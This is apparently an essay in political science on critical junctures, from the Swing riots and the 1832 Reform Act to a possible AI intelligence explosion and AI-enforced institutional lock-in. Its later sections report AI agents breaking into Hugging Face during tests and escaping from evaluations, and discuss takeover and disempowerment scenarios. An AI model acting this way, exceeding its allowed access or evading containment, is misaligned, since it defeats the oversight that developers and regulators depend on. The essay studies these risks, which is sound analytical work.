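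A stricter test would start while the institution still exists. The researcher would name the condition that supports it, predict whether the institution will strengthen or weaken that condition, and measure it at regular intervals. In Kenya, this could have meant counting forged titles from the 1960s onwards. The test would also need a comparison with a similar place that lacks the institution, because the condition might be changing for other reasons, as medical costs were when American employers dropped health insurance. It would have to include institutions whose support eroded and then recovered, so that scholars don't repeat the mistake of studying only collapses. For public policy, *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* comes closer to this standard. It sets out which features of the Affordable Care Act should affect opinion, including burdens such as taxes, and tests these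 expectations with data on change over time.

Even with good measurements, researchers could predict the direction of change much better than its date. In the harbour game, cooperation fails once T exceeds (3 − δ)/(1 − δ). A researcher who had measured T perfectly, but knew only that δ lay between 0.55 and 0.65, could place the threshold only between about 5.4 and 6.7. If T started at 5 and rose by 0.1 a year, cooperation would collapse some time between the fifth year and the eighteenth.

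## Technological revolutions as triggers

In the harbour game, peace between the clans slowly raised what each could gain by cheating. A new technology can shift such conditions from outside. It can change who can use force, as cannon did when they let kings break down noblemen's walls. It can also change whose work employers need, or who can reach an audience and organise strangers. Any of these changes may weaken the people who blocked reform or give their opponents a new reason to attempt it. The best-measured example concerns work and links a farm machine to a change in Britain's electoral law.

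### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husk. English labourers did it by hand through the winter, when farms offered little other work, and it could provide half of their winter income. In 1786 the Scottish millwright Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but after 1810 they improved and spread faster. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could do the work of five.

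In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines and setting fire to farms. The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents, and farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", an invented name. Soldiers eventually put the riots down. Historians have blamed the machines, but also a poor harvest, strained poor relief and the enclosure of common land.

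Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, recorded where threshing machines were used from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from agricultural surveys. Among 9,674 parishes, 26.1 per cent of those with a recorded machine had a riot, compared with 13.6 per cent of the others. This comparison may understate the machines' effect, because farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble. To isolate the effect, Caprettini and Voth used soil type to predict where machines were adopted. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to sow on light soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines regardless of how discontented their labourers were. These parishes also had fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, though they had been no calmer before. By this method, each additional recorded machine caused about 6.4 riots,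 compared with about 0.4 in the simpler comparison.

The larger figure, 6.4 riots per recorded machine, is hard to accept as it stands. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which implies 0.40 riots, more than the 0.31 it actually had. The newspapers missed most machines, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one had any advertised. If one machine in nine was recorded, each real machine caused about 0.7 riots. That makes the effect per machine more believable but leaves the total just as high. At the low end of the estimate's margin of error, machines would account for about two-thirds of the riots. Machines were probably an important cause, but their share is very uncertain.

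### From riots to votes

At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and the rioters were not among them. Large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of parliament, while rich patrons controlled the seats of some nearly empty boroughs. The Whigs under Earl Grey wanted limited reform, and most Tories opposed it. The riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second was in effect a referendum on Grey's reform bill.

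Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After controlling for earlier Whig support and other local differences, they found that each extra riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. That share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the increase to the riots, but by their own figures the riots raised the share to 48.1 per cent, which is closer to two-fifths of the increase. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large. One of these used the walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots spread from there along the roads. They also checked that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before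 most of them.

Aidt and Franck conclude that voters who saw the violence feared revolution and accepted reform to prevent it. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, think the riots may instead have increased the demand for police. Outside London, England had almost no professional police, so property owners paid for order themselves. Many had long opposed a police force because they feared the king would control it. Reducing the Crown's influence over elections and spending made a force safer to create. Cox and colleagues found that towns near the riots later spent about 35 per cent more per head on their new police than other towns did, though the difference is only marginally significant.

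Both motives may have been at work. The Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the English population, by adding mostly middle-class householders. It gave labourers almost nothing, which fits the police explanation well, and two years later the reformed parliament made poor relief harsher. Aidt and Franck's explanation could still hold if the concession was meant to keep the middle classes from joining the poor.

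### A few decisions or a weakened Crown

The bill nearly failed several times. In March 1831 it passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Voters had chosen those members before most of the riots. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) found that violent unrest in the countryside did not influence how members voted, while unrest in the towns had some effect. The Swing riots therefore seem to have influenced reform mainly through the election that followed. The House of Lords then rejected the bill, and Grey resigned in May 1832. After protests in the industrial towns, the Tories failed to form a government. William IV promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary, and the Lords let it pass.

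Ertman, who regards the Act as the work of a few decision-makers, can cite each of these moments as evidence. Morrison (2011) presents an opposing view in *Channeling the “Restless Spirit of Innovation”*. Earlier popular revolts had united the British elite against reform. Morrison argues that a long process of state reform had since deprived the Crown of the patronage it needed to build a coalition against change, and that reformers had less reason to fear that mass protest would end in repression and a stronger monarchy. Pressure from below could therefore succeed in 1832 where it had failed before.

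Morrison explains why the king had so few allies in May 1832, but not why the bill survived a vote that would have gone the other way if one member had switched sides. In Soifer's terms, the weaker Crown looks like a permissive condition and the decisions of 1830 to 1832 like productive ones. Capoccia and Ziblatt (2010), in *The Historical Turn in Democratization Studies*, argue more generally that democracy developed over the long run through a chain of short episodes.

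Peel and Wellington's decision in 1829 to allow Catholics to sit in parliament, one of the key decisions in Ertman's account, may have mattered less than he supposes. It split their party, and many historians trace the fall of Wellington's government in November 1830 to that split. Cox and colleagues studied how 482 English members voted on the motion that brought the government down. After allowing for other influences, they found that members' views on Catholic rights made no significant difference to their votes. Members for counties with more rioters were more likely to vote against the government.

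Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism* that places which gained representation under the Act sent more petitions afterwards, partly because their civic groups became more active. This is a form of increasing returns, since people who had gained representation went on to make further demands.

### Printing presses and railways

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, and when Martin Luther attacked the Church's sale of indulgences in 1517, printers spread his pamphlets across Germany within weeks. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600 than cities without one. Because presses may have gone to cities that were already more open to new ideas, he used distance from Mainz to predict which cities had a press. Distance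 from Mainz may also reflect politics, since nearby cities lay in a divided empire where a prince could protect a preacher, although Rubin adjusted for several such differences.

Railways changed the use of force because trains could bring an army food and ammunition from home. A very large army that lived off the land could not stay in one place for long. In another 2014 article, Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew greatly with the railway and shrank in the late twentieth century, when accurate long-range weapons made large numbers of soldiers less useful. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, which many historians credit with creating the mass army, was a turning point in army size.

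A government that needs millions of soldiers has reason to offer them something. Cox and colleagues cite theories in which rulers trade votes for help in war. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. But Prussia had conscripted men for a century without giving up its three-class franchise, so needing soldiers did not by itself force a government to give them equal votes.

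### Which part is the juncture?

Capoccia and Kelemen's rule on duration makes it hard to call a technological revolution a critical juncture. Meikle's invention came 46 years before the Reform Act, and parliament replaced the Act's voting rules after 35 years. If the whole period from 1786 to 1832 were the juncture, it would be longer than its legacy, and its temporal leverage would be ln(35/46), or about −0.27. The crisis from Wellington's fall to the passage of the Act lasted about 19 months, so with the same 420-month legacy its temporal leverage is ln(420/19), or about 3.1.

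Atlantic trade, printing and railways also spread too slowly to count as critical junctures. Each grew over decades as thousands of people decided separately whether to buy a machine, open a workshop or build a line. Such gradual changes can make a crisis more likely or change who wins it, but only the crisis itself can be short enough to be a juncture. In 1830 the machines were already in place, and the new factors were the poor harvest, the change of government and the news of revolution in France.

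The technology can still matter. A researcher can treat it as an antecedent condition and ask how much it changed the decisions made in the crisis, as Aidt and Franck did for the riots. But evidence that a technology had large effects is not evidence that politicians had a choice.

### The charge of determinism

Explanations that begin with a new technology invite the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology dictates the form of a society. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. In 1962 the historian Lynn White traced feudalism to the stirrup, which let a mounted warrior strike with the full weight of his horse. In White's account, kings then needed expensive cavalry and granted land to pay for it. Critics replied that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups too but still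 fought on foot. White himself had written that "a new device merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter".

The threshing machine also had different effects in different places. Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer who lost his winter work could look for another job, as it was elsewhere. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which the poor had kept animals. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive. Scottish farmers adopted the machine early, but the riots never reached Scotland. Farm workers there usually had contracts for six months or a year, so a machine did not immediately leave them without winter pay.

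Printing supports the same reply. Venice was probably the largest centre of printing in Europe in 1500, and it remained Catholic.

Politics can also affect technology. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting were slower for decades in areas that had Swing riots, though the published article does not repeat the finding. If it is right, the riots somewhat delayed new technology on farms, even though the labourers lost in the courts.

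Such differences affected only the timing of mechanization, since every English farm ended up threshing by machine. But determinists cannot infer the same about institutions, because countries with the same farm machinery went on to have very different electoral laws.

### How long the politics takes

| Technology | Arrival | Political crisis | Institutional choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | About 1450 | Luther's protest, from 1517 | Peace of Augsburg, 1555, which let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism |
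| Threshing machine | 1786 | Riots and fall of Wellington, 1830 | Reform Act, 1832 |
| Railway | 1825 | First World War, 1914–18 | Wider British franchise, 1918 |

In these cases the crisis came 44 to 89 years after the technology, and the institutional choice took another 2 to 38 years. Most of the delay before the Swing riots was the time the threshing machine took to become cheap and reliable. The riots came only 20 years after adoption sped up in 1810. A technology that spread faster, as some people expect of AI, could therefore produce a crisis sooner. But these cases give no reason to think that parliaments or princes would then settle it faster.

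The dates alone are weak evidence. The three cases were chosen because an institution changed, so the table leaves out inventions with no political result. Long lags also make false matches easy, since almost any crisis falls within ninety years of some important invention. The evidence is better for printing and threshing machines, because researchers could compare cities or parishes with different exposure. The link from railways to the vote in 1918 rests much more on the order of events.

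## Would an intelligence explosion be a critical juncture?

Printing, threshing machines and railways took decades to spread, which made them too slow to be critical junctures themselves. An intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, might be fast enough. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a successor better than itself.

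Whether progress then explodes depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to build. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build a new generation, and each generation doubles the speed of its research. If each generation also takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, the next one arrives after 12 × 1.4/2, or 8.4 months, and five generations take about 33 months instead of 60. But if each generation makes research only 1.4 times as fast and the next takes 1.5 times as much work, each generation takes 7 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows even though AI is speeding up research.

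### What the laboratories report

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined "recursive self-improvement" as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor without human involvement. The company, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. It also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though a laboratory can write far more code without building better models any sooner.

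Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company adopts as its models improve, has a more direct test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version, under which Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power. In August Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and in September it still found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

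METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses risks from AI, then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure. In a filing for a share sale that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

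The finding has weak points. Benchmarks cover only tasks that are easy to measure, and Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company removed most of METR's reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive, yet progress had only about doubled. Either the staff exaggerated or something other than their own work, such as computing power for experiments, limits the pace.

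The evidence also concerns one company, where people still direct the work. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds, as in the first example above, but one doubling of pace cannot show that another will follow. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and other researchers were more cautious in a September 2026 paper. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that under some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

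### Would old constraints loosen?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Their premises, in the terms of critical juncture theory, are that the usual constraints on institutions loosen, a few people decide what replaces them, the period is short, and the results last.

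The constraints would loosen because so much would change at once. A century of progress would bring new weapons and means of surveillance, and machines could do work that governments now need soldiers, officials and experts to do. Nagar and Eaves add that legislators move much more slowly than AI developers, so old rules stay in force after they no longer fit.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from their adoption, which is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. They compare AI to electricity, from which factory owners gained little for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor took this history from Paul David, the economist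 who wrote about the QWERTY keyboard. If AI spreads as slowly, legislatures will have decades to adjust, and few constraints will fail at the same time.

This objection is persuasive for wages, schools and hospitals, but less so for security, where a few systems inside one company can cause trouble before anyone else adopts them. In July 2026 more than 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Officials in Brussels soon began asking questions, but they responded as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, with letters, reports and calls for outside testing.

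Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that no past transition was a true singularity, because societies always absorbed the change through new norms and institutions, though he allows that AI may carry extreme risks. But critical junctures produce new institutions, so this history does not count against an intelligence explosion being one. He also writes that the Black Death did not permanently alter systems of government, but Gingerich and Vogler's evidence on German districts contradicts this.

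His tests for a real break are more useful. One is whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight, and METR's report suggests they do not yet. Another is whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than harm grows. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, gave reason to doubt this in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

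### Would a few people decide?

Training the most capable models takes chips and electricity that few organisations can afford. Nagar and Eaves report that the United States and China hold over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. This resembles the situations Capoccia and Kelemen look for, because a small number of people were openly weighing an alternative.

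But a few decision-makers need not have much freedom. If a laboratory that slows down alone loses its customers to rivals, its director can hardly choose to slow down. Competition and existing ownership of chips would then determine what happens, and a historian could explain it without studying anyone's decisions. Slater and Simmons would expect something like this, and so would Acemoglu and Robinson. The support of three rivals for Amodei's proposal suggests that a joint slowdown was a real option. The opposition of the president and the main chip supplier suggests that people who already held power could block it. The records of those weeks, when historians can read them, will be better evidence than either side's public statements.

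Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios about AI leave out collective action and conflict. People respond to what they believe is coming, so the expectation of superintelligence could set off mobilisation and counter-mobilisation before the technology arrives. He calls such a break a social singularity. Similarly, in a bank run, customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail. If Jedlička is right, voters and strikers could matter as much as company directors, as strikers did in Spain before the Moncloa Pacts. The period could still be a critical juncture, but a study limited to six boardrooms would miss much of it.

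### Would it be short, and would the results last?

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine a century's events packed into ten years while people think and negotiate at their usual speed. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours. Some options that need long negotiation, such as a treaty with inspections, would be unavailable, so leaders would rely more on what they had prepared beforehand.

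*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow alternative to an intelligence explosion, with no decisive moment. In this scenario, employers replace workers and then managers with AI, so people lose economic influence. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture. Governments that run on AI no longer need citizens' work or consent, and institutions stop serving human interests. Each step looks like a sensible local decision. In Capoccia and Kelemen's terms, this is closer to a tipping point than to a critical juncture.

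Jedlička objects that every feedback in this account pushes in the same direction. People who lose their jobs or influence are likely to resist, as the English threshers did, and their resistance could slow or reverse the process. The scenario also allows for an earlier juncture, as wartime wage controls preceded the slow decline of American health insurance. A decision about whether an AI system may legally sign contracts or hold office, for example, could set the limits of a drift that lasts a generation.

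Under Capoccia and Kelemen's formula, temporal leverage depends on how long the transition takes. For a legacy of fifty years, it is ln(50/5), or 2.3, if the transition takes five years, but ln(50/30), or 0.51, if it takes thirty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some results of an intelligence explosion would be very hard to reverse, for example if one group gained early control of the most capable systems. Nobody can confirm this now. Collier and Munck hold that a critical juncture must have a legacy, so under their rule it is too early to say whether an intelligence explosion would be one. Researchers can at least use Capoccia and Kelemen's definition to identify which institutions are open to choice.

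### Four institutions in 2026

**Company self-governance.** Anthropic wrote its threshold, can rewrite it, and judges whether it has crossed it. Rodriguez explains that by the time it crosses the threshold, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Whether something is "plausibly" due to AI is a judgment, so the wording leaves Anthropic discretion. The policy has weak protection against quiet revision, because little prevents an amendment and few outsiders depend on the rule. METR's visit adds some protection, and so does the share sale, since investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing. The directors clearly have options, so 2026 may turn out to be a juncture for company self-governance. That depends on whether outside investigations become routine, and METR has completed only one of this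 kind.

**United States federal oversight.** On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that promises internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the outcome as continued self-regulation. Days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that it would also include the vice president and the treasury secretary. At a meeting on 3 December, covered in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January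 date.

The main alternative was a binding federal law, which the United States still lacks. The autumn therefore looks like a near miss at most, though the moment may not have passed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), and take control in January. They can then pass a bill, but Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses.

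In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and expected to begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. At the summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

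Trump and Xi have wide discretion here, which fits the idea of a critical juncture, but they have founded very few institutions. Washington tightened its controls on AI chips only days before the summit. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has about two years left in office. His successor could more easily keep an incident channel with its own staff and procedures than his friendship with Xi.

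**European Union powers over AI models.** Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. The Commission had learned about some of these incidents from the press. Virkkunen said formal investigations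 could follow.

The critical juncture for these powers probably came earlier, in late 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but in December negotiators agreed on binding duties. If the three governments had prevailed, the Commission might now depend on voluntary answers, as Washington does. Developments since then look more like the growth of European law after Article 177, in which each case gives officials experience and material for the next.

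An intelligence explosion could therefore begin with some of its institutions already in place, and it would become a critical juncture for the others at different times. Of the four, the dialogue is the most open and the EU's powers are the least open.

### What the theory predicts

Critical juncture theory supports five predictions about choices made in such a period. Some have much better historical support than others.

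| Prediction | Strength | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Those in position at the opening decide most | Strong | People with no part in the talks of 2026 write most of the rules in force in 2030 |
| Earlier differences between countries widen | Weak | American and European rules for AI models grow more alike |
| Stopgaps last | Weak | The accord's audits end with the present administration |
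| Effects surprise their authors | Strong | The rules' main effects match forecasts from when officials wrote them |
| Restoration of the old order is possible | Strong | Early repeal fails even where a majority wants it |

A fast transition favours people already in position because newcomers have little time to organise. Six companies, a task force and two heads of state did most of the American negotiating in the autumn of 2026, while unions, smaller developers and most other governments had no part in it. Similarly, about a dozen people mattered in Germany in January 1933. But those who write the rules do not always benefit from them, as Poland's communists discovered. Excluded groups may also return as opponents, as Venezuela's Communists did.

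Nagar and Eaves expect countries' institutions to diverge because AI affects many sectors in different ways, law changes slowly, access is very unequal (2.2 billion people are still offline), and governments disagree about what AI is. Some governments see AI mainly as a way to build industry and others as a source of catastrophe, whereas few doubted in 2020 that Covid-19 was an infectious disease. Nagar and Eaves expect more divergence if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated. Existing law can also shape the response to AI by default. They cite a study that found American platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright breaches but left up those reported as privacy breaches, because specific law covered only the copyright reports.

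The EU's AI Act imposes fines, while the White House accord relies on companies' signatures, and this contrast fits their prediction. However, both call for outside experts to check the most capable models, so the two systems are converging on at least one practice. Henriques and Palma's findings also weaken the historical case for divergence by casting doubt on the Atlantic example.

The accord is the obvious test of whether stopgaps last. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. A judge in a negligence case might ask whether a developer did what its competitors had promised to do. Most emergency measures from the pandemic, however, expired on schedule, whereas employers' health insurance outlived the wartime wage controls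 because people had come to rely on it. So what the auditors do after December, and whether anyone comes to depend on their reports, should matter more than the accord's text.

Surprise is likely because leaders in a crisis focus on the next few months and cannot foresee who will later use their rules. The theory cannot predict which rule will cause it. One candidate is an executive order that Trump signed on the same day as the accord. It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Arnold & Porter found that it changes very little immediately. But it also started a sixty-day process to draft a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, it could unintentionally change which products fall under every statute that uses the old term.

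A juncture can also end with the old arrangement back in place, as Egypt's did after 2011. The accord has no legal force, so the next president could abandon it without asking Congress. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 before they had ever applied, though it also strengthened enforcement. Such reversals should be easiest in the first years, before companies have built their products and departments around the rules. However, a restored rule would not have the same effect as before. If progress continued at anything like the rate METR measured, self-regulation that returned in 2029 would cover far more capable systems than it did in 2025.

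## Would advanced AI make institutions more or less durable?

The audits, fines and talks that governments set up in 2026 will last only if something protects them once their founders have left office. In earlier cases, protection came from the expense of setting up a replacement and the effort of learning it, the need for everyone to change together, the power of the people who benefited, and the belief that the rules were right. Advanced AI would weaken some of these protections and strengthen others.

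### Cheaper to replace

AI would cut some set-up costs far more than others. Suppose a new tax code would be worth 2 a year more than the old one and would cost 30 to introduce, with 20 going to drafting, software and retraining and 10 to compensating the losers. The reform would pay for itself in fifteen years. If AI cut the 20 to 2, it would take six. But AI would not reduce the compensation, which is most of the cost of some reforms. A government that replaced contributory pensions with individual savings might use AI to register every worker quickly, but it would still have to ask one generation to pay for both current retirees' pensions and its own retirement.

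Cheap reform also shortens the life of whatever it brings in, because the next government can replace the new code just as easily.

The effort of learning new rules would also do less to keep old ones in place. If an AI adviser can master a new civil code in a day, lawyers and small firms can work under it at once. But the loss of human skill could make institutions more durable. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an extreme scenario in which people who compete with AI invest less in learning and have fewer skilled people to learn from. A tax office that had dismissed its inspectors could not easily return to human inspection, so its AI system would be hard to remove even if the tax law were easy to change. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, similarly argue that regulation often arrives after developers have made design choices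 whose effects are difficult to undo.

AI should weaken coordination effects where people mainly want to do what everyone else does. Good machine translation makes it less important for a country to have one official language. Software could also survey millions of people about which alternative they would accept and arrange for all of them to switch on one day. Swedish officials needed four years to prepare for the country's switch to driving on the right in the 1960s, even though most drivers hardly care which side of the road they use. Software would help less where people want different outcomes and care a great deal about them, as parties do with electoral law.

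Governments have so far been slow to make use of AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. If other departments are like this one, set-up costs will fall much more slowly than the software improves.

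### Fewer people who can refuse

Prussia's three-class franchise fell in 1918 after sailors mutinied. Every regime that rests on power is vulnerable to such disobedience, because even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Carvalho argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and it would require cheap robots as well as capable AI.

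Surveillance would also need fewer people. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman estimated the cost of the extreme case, in which one AI system constantly watches each person. In 2022, renting chips that do roughly as much computing as a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour, or 87,600 dollars a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so after ten years the cost would be between 292 and 14,600 dollars per person per year. The higher figure is about what the world now produces per head, so at the slow rate nobody could afford this surveillance for at least another decade, unless AI also made the world much richer, as Finnveden and colleagues expect. They think a dominant regime would need much less surveillance than this, mainly control over weapons and over ways of escaping its territory.

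Advanced AI could make institutions more durable without protecting the ones that exist now. In February 1981, Spanish officers seized parliament and one regional commander sent tanks into Valencia. The king told the other commanders to stay loyal, and the constitution survived because nearly all of them chose to keep their troops in barracks. An army of machines that obeyed one commander would remove the safeguard of officers who can refuse to join a coup, and would then protect whatever he put in the constitution's place.

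Advanced AI could strengthen or weaken the legitimacy of political institutions. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that AI-driven change could outstrip institutions' ability to adapt and erode trust in democracy, and that widespread loss of work could bring unrest. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) objects that a few people at very few companies are choosing whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that a board of directors cannot stand in for the public. People might also doubt the legitimacy of rules that those companies helped to write. But a government that used AI to pay every benefit on time and answer every question might gain public consent that slower governments never had. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people keep their livelihoods, which nobody knows yet.

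### A constitution that enforces itself

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that, given AGI, it would be feasible to build institutions that could last for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They leave open how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

Their argument begins with the claim that computers can preserve a goal by storing several copies and using the majority value for each digit. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000 and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them on different continents.

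An AI system charged with preserving an institution would also have to apply its goal to situations that the founders never imagined, and its values might slowly change if it kept learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restoring an unaltered copy of the original system for each hard case. Officials or other AI systems would give several copies the facts in different orders and compare their judgments. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), likens this to asking Madison and Hamilton what they meant instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Consulting the original system would prevent conversion, since lawyers could give the American commerce clause new purposes partly because nobody could ask the men who wrote it. It could also prevent drift, if the system adjusted figures such as the minimum wage as conditions changed.

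Finally, the institution must survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and rebellion as things that have ended past regimes. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Their case therefore depends heavily on the institution having no serious rival at home or abroad.

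The weakest assumption is that AI systems would reliably do what the institution wanted. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody has solved this problem, but they think a dominant institution with enough time could solve it using slow and expensive methods. An intelligence explosion would leave little time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that developers cannot yet guarantee obedience even in tests. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if the problem remains unsolved, AI systems with their own aims would probably end up in charge, so politics would still not go on as before.

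Holden Karnofsky argued that this century might settle the very long-term future. He later called lock-in a weak point of that argument, in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* partly addresses this gap with detailed engineering reasons why a stable order could work, but it gives much less evidence that any group could impose one.

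### Extending power a little at a time

MacAskill thinks a ruler would not need permanent control at the start. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then use those twenty years to make itself secure for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

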